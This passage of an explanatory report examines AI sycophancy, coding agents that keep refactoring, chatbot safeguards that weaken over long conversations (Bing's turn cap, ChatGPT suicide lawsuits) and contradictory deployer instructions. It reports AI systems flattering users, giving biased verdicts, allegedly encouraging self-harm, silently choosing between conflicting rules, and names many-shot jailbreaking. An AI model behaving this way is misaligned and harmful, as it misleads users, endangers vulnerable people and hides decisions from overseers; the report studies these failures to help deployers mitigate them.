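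In a simplified case, every answer that agrees with the user gets one score and every answer that corrects the user gets another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores and β measures how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. If β × gap is 1, a model that agreed half the time before training will agree 73 percent of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1 percent of the time will agree less than 3 percent of the time. A biased reward therefore changes the rate of agreement most where the model was already split between agreeing and correcting.

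Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds, using factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on those questions and fell on the rest.

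The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o plausible, but it cannot confirm it because the reward models tested were not OpenAI's. Users who give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up are rating responses to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse in this situation, because the person who wrote a prompt may share the mistake in it.

### What sycophancy does to users

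The best evidence of harm concerns advice on personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The human rate is zero only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict, but 51 percent is still a high rate of disagreement with the community.

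They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than those who used the other version, and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not significantly weaken the effects, which is one more reason not to rely on a label or warning. The experiments measured judgments and intentions stated after a single session, while lawsuits over GPT-4o conversations allege far graver harm.

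Sycophancy also affects study and work, where the people who most need correction may be the least likely to get it. *Check My Work?* (2025) reports that, across five models, students who suggested a wrong answer were much less likely to get the right one. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a sycophantic assistant reinforced the misconceptions of novices who used it to debug a machine-learning system.

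### Sycophancy in current models

Newer models still have the weakness, though its form has changed. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. When the user said they had already chosen an option, agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh tested both options for each decision, so the rise cannot be due to one of them being better.

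Many recent models resist agreeing when the user ends with "right?". Compared with how often it agreed when asked a neutral question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user ended with "right?", but 48 points more often when the user had settled on the option. A developer that tested only the "right?" wording could conclude that it had fixed the problem.

Either choice in these pairs was defensible, so agreeing was not an error. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) used about 42,000 factual questions with definite answers. All 14 of the open models tested did worse when the user suggested a wrong answer. The most damaging wording presented the mistake as a shared belief ("We think the answer is X") and cut average accuracy from 57 to 28 percent. Whether the user claimed to be an expert made little difference.

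The rate also varies by subject. According to figures Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations overall in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. A company that deploys an AI relationship coach should therefore not rely on a low overall rate.

### Coding agents that keep editing

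An agent can be too compliant in what it does as well as in what it says. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 60 small, already clean Java codebases. A simulated developer asked for more refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) ten times in a row, never giving a goal or a reason. Most of the improvement in code quality came in the first round, but the agents left the code alone in only 454 of the 3,000 rounds.

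On the 50 shortest programs, the models changed between 8 and 31 times the original amount of code, on average, before they first stopped. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, after about three rounds, but when the requests continued it resumed editing and changed another 6.7 times the original amount. On larger student projects, it edited the code in 72 percent of the rounds in which it also indicated that no change was needed. That figure may be too high, because the keyword search used to find such statements could have caught remarks about only part of the code.

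Jiang and colleagues made the simulated user demanding, and an agent that refactors when told to is following instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how much needless editing happens in ordinary use. But they do show that a deployer cannot count on the agent to decide when the work is finished. In a smaller test, neither more reasoning effort nor more expert-sounding requests helped. The deployer can set the stopping point itself by allowing one round of refactoring, requiring a specific goal for any further round, and rejecting edits that don't improve a chosen measure of quality. Unneeded edits create lasting work because someone has to review and maintain them.

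### What a deployer can do without retraining

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable and makes some models more sycophantic. The instruction can also overcorrect. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models full accounts from both sides of 60 disputes, changing only which side the user called "mine". Both models favored the user's side. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user. The sentence about the bonus that worked for So and Imas was much more specific than this instruction.

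A deployer can instead remove the information that triggers the bias. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with neutral labels such as "Person D", so that the model could not tell which side was the user's. Authorship labels can bias a model even when no human is involved. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that models scored identical work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was credited to another source.

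Rewording the user's stated view is less dependable than removing it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found much less sycophancy when prompts said "they believe" instead of "I believe". But *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), tested changing "I believe" to "the user believes", which still tells the model what the user thinks. It found that this helped only slightly, and less than a plain instruction not to be sycophantic.

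Hiding users' opinions from a model can make it less accurate, because users are often right. Seo and colleagues found that every model they tested was most accurate when the user suggested the correct answer. A deployer should therefore remove the author's name and preference but keep the evidence and reasons behind the plan. The writing style or a project's name may still identify the author.

Neutral questions have better support. Dubois and colleagues took 40 debatable questions and rewrote each as statements of varying confidence. Three models gave far more sycophantic answers to the statements than to the questions. The researchers then tried remedies for the statements and estimated sycophancy on a statistical scale on which lower is better:

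| Remedy | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Same model turns the statement into a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| Separate model writes the question | −0.55 |

AI graders did the scoring, and each test was a single exchange, so the effect may be weaker in long conversations. Asking a question also does little good if the message still states the user's preference. In Parikh's study, the users who said they had "settled on" an option then asked a neutral question about it.

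There is also no single neutral wording. On the same decisions, Parikh got 31 percent agreement by naming both options and asking whether one was better, and 71 percent by asking "Should I go with ...?" about that option. A deployer comparing two versions of a workflow therefore has to word the question the same way in both. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) recommends that care workers ask about the ethical considerations of a measure instead of saying they plan to introduce it and asking how to proceed.

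A fresh session can serve as the reviewer because it has not seen the earlier conversation. Christian and Mazor tested whether this is necessary for decisions about people, such as loans and promotions. They showed a model the full case, then a version without race or gender, and told it to consider only the second. This left its answers further from those of a model that had never seen the removed details than they would have been with no intervention. A new session that received only the edited case never saw those details.

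Using a blinded copy of the model fails if the original session can override the copy's verdict. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted its blinded copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when the verdict favored the user and 76 percent when it did not. The deployer should send the blinded verdict directly to the person who needs it. The deployer should also write the edited case, since the models seldom asked for a blinded opinion on a dispute unprompted and often left out necessary information when they did. The extra session takes time and computing, and it will repeat any error unrelated to who the user is.

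Requiring counterarguments is the least tested of these measures. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes, as a baseline, a prompt instructing the model to point out flawed assumptions and missing evidence. The prompt also includes instructions for other broad changes in behavior, so even a good result would not isolate the effect of counterarguments. A model that must object to every plan will also object to good ones, and managers may learn to skip the objections. Counterarguments are probably more useful as material for a human reviewer than as a correction to the model's verdict.

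### An invented test of 200 plans

In this invented example, the company with the agreeable assistant tests it on 200 past plans. The assistant reviews each plan twice in fresh sessions, once labeled "mine" and once labeled "a colleague's", with everything else the same. It approves 82 percent of the plans when they are labeled "mine" and 61 percent when they are labeled "a colleague's".

The plans were identical, so the 21-point gap cannot come from their quality. At least 42 of the 164 plans approved as "mine" were not approved as "a colleague's". A manager whose own plan is approved should therefore expect that at least one in four such approvals depended on the label.

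Some verdicts would change between any two runs, so the company should also repeat the test with each label to measure how much verdicts vary by chance. If 50 plans gained approval under the "mine" label and 8 lost it, the 21-point gap would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, too small to explain the gap.

The gap does not show which approval rate is right. The assistant may be too kind to the user, too hard on colleagues, or both. Labeling every plan "a colleague's" would treat managers equally, but the assistant might then reject good plans.

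The company should instead remove names and stated preferences before the review, ask the same neutral question about every plan, and use a fresh session each time. People who don't know the authors should then judge the plans whose verdicts changed, and the company should compare their judgments with the assistant's unlabeled verdicts. Repeating the labeled test would prove little, because the new workflow removes the labels and so closes the gap even if the reviews are poor. The work takes 400 short reviews, some repeats and a few days of staff time, a small effort for a company that commits money on the assistant's advice.

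### Whether users have chosen this

Some users want encouragement, and denying it to all of them would be condescending. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, found that people rated its quality 9 percent higher. Bluntness can also be a failure. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested 18 models on 230 requests for advice or support. When distressed users wanted only comfort, the worst model tried to solve their problems 42 percent of the time.

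A deployer can usually correct a sycophantic model's judgment without making the model less warm. Ariel and Laban had raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence from an answer and check whether a complete answer remained, which it did for many warm answers. OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode included a plan to offer several personalities so that users could choose the tone.

Choosing a kind tone is different from choosing a biased verdict. A manager who submits a plan for review wants to know whether it is good, and cannot see that the assistant would have rejected the same plan from someone else. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and those people had hardly agreed to a biased one. The manager could knowingly accept the bias if the company offered a mode for encouragement and said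 plainly that it was not a review. Even then, the manager could not accept it on behalf of the workers whose jobs depend on the plan.

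## Long conversations: Bing's turn limit and the ChatGPT lawsuits

Some chatbots behave worse the longer a conversation lasts. Deployers can control length unusually easily, because software can count turns without interpreting the text. Microsoft limited the number of turns in February 2023 for its Bing chatbot, whose bad replies were mostly just embarrassing. OpenAI later acknowledged a far more dangerous form of the problem, in conversations with people at risk of suicide, and chose other remedies.

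### Bing's turn limit

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. OpenAI had built the underlying model, GPT-4, so OpenAI was the developer and Microsoft was the deployer. Within days, testers were posting strange and hostile replies from the chatbot. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

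Microsoft wrote in its blog series *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies in a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied users' tone.

On February 17, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier exchange from the model's context.

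Microsoft expected few people to mind the cap, since its data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the 1 percent figure understates the effect, because the cap also cut short every conversation that ran past five turns but had fewer than 50 messages. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that many users lamented the change and argued that the chatbot's eccentricities had made it interesting. Others told Microsoft that they needed longer chats to search effectively.

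Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. The daily limit had reached 100 by February 24, according to Willison. In June the limits rose to 30 turns per session and 300 per day, as Okemwa (2023) reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. In April 2024 Microsoft removed both limits for businesses that paid for its Copilot assistant.

The cap is a clear case of avoiding a trigger by design, because a five-turn session cannot reach 15 questions. Microsoft introduced it ten days after launch and did not have to retrain a model that another company had built. It treated the cap as a stopgap, and by June it was allowing sessions twice as long as those in which it had first reported trouble.

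It is less clear whether Microsoft should have acted before the launch. The company said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate chats. However, Willison and Popular Science both point to a complaint about the chatbot's behavior posted on a public support forum in November 2022, when Microsoft was testing a version in India. One complaint is weak evidence of a pattern, but Microsoft's own testers could easily have held some 50-turn conversations, so the difficulty of finding the problem internally is a poor excuse.

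By April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) listed the turn limit as its remedy for "conversational drift". Anyone who deployed a chatbot after that had public notice that a conversation's length alone could cause such drift.

### How safeguards weaken

OpenAI made a more serious admission on August 26, 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer the safeguards should have prevented.

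A long chat changes the text the model receives but not its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Before each reply, the software sends the model the standing instructions and as much of the conversation as fits in the context window, and the model generates a continuation.

As the conversation grows, the instructions make up a smaller share of that text. A 500-word set of instructions is half of the total when the conversation is also 500 words long, and about 1 percent when the conversation reaches 50,000 words. The model's own replies also accumulate. If they have been intimate or gloomy for hours, another reply like them becomes more likely, even if training made it very unlikely at the start. OpenAI did not say how much either effect contributed to ChatGPT's failures.

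*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li et al., 2024) reports that pairs of chatbots given fixed instructions drifted significantly from those instructions within eight rounds of talking to each other. The model gave the opening instructions less weight as the dialogue went on. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) tested prompts filled with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful requests. The more such exchanges a prompt contained, the more often the model answered a harmful request itself. Those prompts were a deliberate attack, but a long conversation that has gone wrong gives the model similar examples to follow.

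Long conversations also reduce accuracy. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Philippe Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, given either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent when the tasks came in pieces. The models often guessed at missing details early and then kept relying on those guesses.

A model's behavior depends on the subject of a conversation as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) tracked the internal activity of three open models during simulated conversations. The models kept to their usual assistant persona when they helped with code, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A turn limit that applies to everyone would therefore interrupt many harmless coding sessions to shorten a few risky conversations.

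These experiments make OpenAI's account plausible, but none of them measured how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users, so they do not show how often its safeguards failed.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI had introduced break reminders for long sessions earlier in August 2025, as eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* reported. A week after its admission, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It also promised parental controls.

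In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that it had also trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation, and had added "safety summaries" that carry those signs into later conversations. A separate model writes these summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. For example, a user might write on Monday about wanting to die, then open a new chat on Wednesday and ask a question that would be harmless from almost anyone else. Without information from Monday's conversation, ChatGPT would have no reason for caution. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

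OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after. A 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. Still, the original rate cannot have been above 67 percent, because half as much again would exceed 100. Before the update, then, ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long self-harm tests. (If OpenAI meant percentage points, it failed in at least half.)

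OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower. In October 2025, it had reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 percent reliable in long, challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The model and tests were different, but the contrast shows that a reliability figure means little without a description of the test.

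The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal in later conversations. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the summaries, but this finding does not show how often the system flags people wrongly. Simulated conversations also cannot show whether fewer people come to harm.

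### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on the day OpenAI published its admission. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it over several months. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him harm himself. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn of the product's dangers.

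The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that nothing ended the conversations. If that is true, OpenAI knew about more than a general weakness in long chats. The flags would have identified a particular user in a dangerous pattern, like Tesla's record of George McGee's 23 strikeouts. An automated flag doesn't mean a person read the messages, but OpenAI decided what its system would do after flagging them.

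In the answer it filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

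The history of risk bears on causation, which may be the hardest thing for the family to prove. The terms of use are a weaker defense, because teenagers ignoring an age limit and people in distress writing about self-harm are about as foreseeable as misuse can be. The 100 referrals are compatible with the family's account. OpenAI itself says ChatGPT can recommend a hotline early in a conversation and still give a dangerous answer much later.

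The family has asked the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when self-harm comes up, among other measures. That would prevent the chatbot from giving a harmful answer later in the same conversation, but it could also cut off someone who has just confided in it and was unwilling to tell anyone else.

### The coordinated cases and *Lyons*

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that *Raine* and 11 other California cases proceed together. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over, and made no finding about ChatGPT or any death.

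The lawyers who sought coordination argued that the cases shared a theory of defective design. They alleged that OpenAI fostered dependency through humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, constant encouragement to keep talking, and a memory that stored intimate details. Several of these features would make long conversations more likely and more dangerous. Much of the litigation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI briefly made even more sycophantic in April 2025.

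By December 1, 2026, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken and a few weeks before it announced safety summaries. OpenAI could hardly claim not to have known of the weakness by then, but the family would still have to prove that it contributed to his death.

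A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would leave the families to prove negligence. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the maker of another chatbot, Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than ideas expressed in it. That ruling does not bind a California court. But turn limits, reminders and alarms are also design choices, so a deployer that neglects them would be exposed to product claims under similar reasoning.

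*Lyons v. OpenAI* is a separate federal case about two deaths in Connecticut. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Emily Lyons, who administers his estate, alleges that hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT confirmed and deepened his belief that his family was spying on him and that his mother wanted to kill him. The executor of his mother's estate had already brought a similar case in state court.

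OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported. He reasoned that the state case might not settle the federal one, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known about the particular risk. The company might have known that ChatGPT could worsen a user's risk of suicide without knowing that it could contribute to violence against someone else. Seeborg did not decide whether the allegations were true.

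OpenAI made a similar argument in another lawsuit, brought by a woman who alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company can fairly say that it cannot predict one user's crime, but that is a weaker answer to the charge that it knew its safeguards faded in long chats, because a deployer can act on a known pattern without predicting which users it will affect.

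### The suits by state attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight October suits as coordinated, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages.

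The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged.

These remain allegations. But because the main charge concerns what OpenAI said, the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. OpenAI's August 2025 admission could help either side, because it shows both that the company knew of the weakness and that it disclosed it. The states would therefore have a stronger case about assurances made before that date. If companies conclude that disclosure only invites lawsuits, they may disclose less. Courts can reduce that risk by judging a company on what it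 did after it learned of a weakness, not on the disclosure itself.

### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, sets rules that address some of these concerns. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant such as ChatGPT arguably falls under the law because many people use it for companionship, even if its maker didn't intend that use.

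An operator may offer a companion chatbot only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. It must publish details of this protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the larger of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

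The break rule addresses conversation length directly but weakly. It covers only users the operator knows are minors, which leaves out adults such as Soelberg. Users can dismiss the notice it requires, and a fast typist can exchange hundreds of messages in three hours. The protocol rule is potentially stronger because it concerns what the chatbot produces. But SB 243 does not explicitly require operators to test the protocol in long conversations, so an operator could have one that works on the third turn and fails on the three-hundredth. A court might still decide that a protocol with such a known gap does not satisfy the law.

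From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. This number could mislead regulators. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine's conversations alone would have added more than 100 referrals, and each would have counted as the protocol working. The law requires operators to have safeguards but largely leaves it to them to find out whether those safeguards keep working as a conversation gets longer. A better report would include how often the chatbot gave unsafe answers after a referral, measured at different conversation lengths.

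### Cap, reminder, new model or person

A deployer that knows its chatbot weakens over long conversations has at least four options.

| Measure | What it prevents | Cost to people who want long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Session cap | The buildup of text that triggers the weakness | They lose their place and must explain everything again |
| Break reminder | Some unplanned long sessions | A brief interruption |
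| Change of model | Errors that the second model makes less often | Slower replies and a sudden change of tone |
| Handoff to a person | Further reliance on the chatbot in a crisis | Less privacy, and a possible wait |

A session cap is the most reliable way to keep a conversation short, but it does not stop people from returning to the chatbot. Under Bing's first limits, a user could hold ten five-turn sessions a day. A cap can also remove protection, because clearing the conversation clears the warning signs in it. Safety summaries address this gap, so a deployer that caps sensitive conversations should carry a short safety note into the next session. If the chatbot's memory also carries over the old intimacy or delusion, the fresh start is only partial.

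Break reminders are so easy to add that deployers have little reason to omit them. They can help someone who has lost track of time. But a reminder is unlikely to make a person leave if they believe the chatbot is the only one who understands them, so it cannot be the main safeguard for the users most at risk.

Switching models lets the user continue, but the deployer first has to recognize that the conversation has become dangerous, and OpenAI has said that its classifiers sometimes underestimate severity. The second model may also drift if it receives the same long transcript. A deployer should test the replacement on long conversations that have already gone wrong, and consider giving it a short summary instead of the full text.

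Handing the conversation to a person is the only one of the four measures that does not depend on the chatbot behaving well during a crisis, but it is also the most expensive. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each needed half an hour with a trained worker, the work would occupy 15,000 people full time. OpenAI could not have hired and trained that many people immediately, and some users would stop confiding in ChatGPT if they expected a stranger to read their messages.

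A deployer can reduce the conflict with privacy by reserving handoffs for the most serious cases and by letting users choose whom it contacts. In August 2025, OpenAI was already sending conversations about plans to harm others to human reviewers, who could alert the police about an imminent threat. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. It was considering a feature that would let users name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to reach in severe cases. This would intrude less on privacy because the user would have agreed in advance, but the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

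The right measure depends on what people use the chatbot for. A search engine can cap sessions with little loss. A coding assistant needs long sessions, but its users are rarely in crisis when they use it. A companion chatbot invites long, intimate conversations, so its operator has the strongest duty to test it in conversations of that length and to pay for human help. Once the operator's own system has flagged the same user hundreds of times, a reminder to take a break is no longer enough.

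## Conflicting instructions: from the GPT-5 guide to tests on agents

A model can become less likely to follow clear instructions as a conversation grows. Other instructions fail from the first message because they contradict each other. Deployers seldom intend these contradictions, but several people edit the same prompt over months, each adds a sensible rule, and nobody checks it against the existing ones.

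In August 2025, OpenAI warned customers in its *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025) that contradictory or vague instructions can do more damage to GPT-5 than to other models. GPT-5 follows instructions so closely that it uses reasoning to try to reconcile contradictory ones "rather than picking one instruction at random". The deployer pays for the extra reasoning and waits for it. The guide gives no figures for the waste, but reports that several early users found contradictions in their main prompts and got much better results after removing them.

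### The scheduling assistant

The guide's example is a prompt for an invented assistant that books appointments for a healthcare startup. In the full prompt, which OpenAI published with the guide, the assistant sorts patients by urgency, from Red (an appointment within two hours) through Orange and Yellow to Green (within seven days). Two of its rules collide:

- Never schedule an appointment unless the chart records the patient's explicit consent.
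- In Red and Orange cases, assign the earliest same-day slot as the first action, without contacting the patient.

Each rule makes sense by itself, since the first protects patients from appointments they did not want and the second keeps urgent patients from losing a slot while the assistant waits for a reply. The rules conflict when a Red patient's chart records no consent, because the assistant must either book without permission or leave an urgent patient without a slot. Most requests don't trigger this conflict. Only the first rule applies to a Green patient, and the assistant can follow both for a Red patient whose chart records consent. A tester who tried ten ordinary requests could easily miss the problem.

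The prompt has a second contradiction. It tells the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but also to tell patients with highly urgent symptoms to call 911 immediately. Kotha and colleagues fixed this by adding an instruction to skip the lookup in an emergency. This is a good exception because it specifies when it applies and which rule it overrides.

Their fix for the booking rule is weaker. The assistant now assigns the slot "after informing the patient", which they describe as consistent with scheduling only with consent. But a patient who has heard about an appointment has not necessarily agreed to it. A clinic could instead write:

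1. If the symptoms suggest an emergency, tell the patient to call 911 before doing anything else.
2. Otherwise, look up the patient's record first.
3. Never book without consent recorded in the chart, however urgent the case.
4. If a Red or Orange patient has no recorded consent, hold the earliest slot and contact the patient. Book once the chart records consent. If the patient does not reply within ten minutes, alert the duty nurse.

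If two of these rules conflict, follow the one with the lower number and tell the duty nurse.

Holding a slot keeps the patient's place without booking anything, so the assistant can now follow both rules. The clinic had to decide that consent outranks speed. Another clinic might put speed first, for instance when patients are too ill to reply. If nobody at the clinic decides, the model's behavior will determine which rule gives way for each patient. The rewrite takes perhaps an hour of a clinician's time, and some held slots go unused. OpenAI could not do it because it does not know which rule the clinic would rather give up.

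### How models are meant to rank instructions

Developers train models to rank instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then messages OpenAI inserts, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. (OpenAI calls the deployer the "developer", meaning the developer of the app.) Web pages and tool results have no authority by default. If a tutoring company tells the model to give only hints, and a student tells it to ignore that and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints.

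Anthropic uses a similar order in its constitution for its Claude models, with Anthropic first, then "operators" (deployers), then users, but calls this "not a strict hierarchy". An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should also always refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk, so it should tell the scheduling patient to call 911 no matter what the clinic's lookup rule requires.

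Neither ranking settles the conflict over consent, because both rules come from the deployer and sit in the same message. OpenAI breaks ties between instructions of equal rank by letting a later message replace an earlier one, but this does not help within a single message. Favoring whichever rule comes later in the prompt would also be a poor guide to the clinic's wishes, since a rule's position may reflect only when someone added it.

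For such cases, OpenAI wants the model to consider the overall purpose of its instructions, and to ask before taking an action with serious consequences if the user may have made a mistake. Anthropic wants Claude to work out what the operator would most plausibly want. In its example, an operator tells Claude to respond only in formal English and a user writes in French, so Claude might answer formally in both languages. But the clinic's prompt has two purposes, speed and consent, which conflict with each other.

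### Whether models freeze

A model with contradictory instructions can do one of four things. For the Red patient with no recorded consent, the assistant can stall or refuse, leaving the patient without an appointment. It can ask the patient or a nurse what to do. It can choose one instruction openly, by booking the slot and reporting that the chart records no consent, so that someone can cancel. Or it can choose silently, by booking the slot and reporting only the time.

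A silent choice between conflicting instructions is the hardest for the deployer to correct, because the result looks like ordinary work. Staff are more likely to notice if the assistant stalls, though perhaps too late for an urgent patient. Asking which instruction to follow is usually best if someone can answer in time.

Deployers nevertheless have reasons to discourage agents from asking. Kotha and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that GPT-5 sometimes stopped to consult the user, which Cursor considered needless friction. One of the guide's sample prompts instructs an agent not to ask a human to confirm its assumptions, because it "can always adjust later", and to document them for the user afterward. That is sensible for a draft of code but wrong for an email to a client, which the agent can't unsend. The guide partly allows for this by recommending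 that agents be quicker to ask before a payment or deletion than before a search.

### Saved memory against written procedures

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) measured how often models ask, choose openly or choose silently when instructions conflict. Besides the current request, many agents draw on memory, meaning notes that the software saved from earlier sessions with the user, and on written procedures from the deployer, often called skills. Different teams build the two systems, and the software typically loads both into the same part of the prompt without marking which outranks the other.

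In one scenario, the agent's memory recorded that the user always deployed software to an old server, but the procedure required a new one, and the user asked only to start the deployment. Pandey wrote 52 scenarios, 13 for each of four kinds of conflict: over facts, output format, steps, and permissions. In a permission conflict, one source forbade an action that the other required. For example, the user's saved note might forbid any database migration without approval, while the procedure required an immediate migration whenever the agent found a mismatch. Pandey recorded only which source the agent followed and did not treat either as correct.

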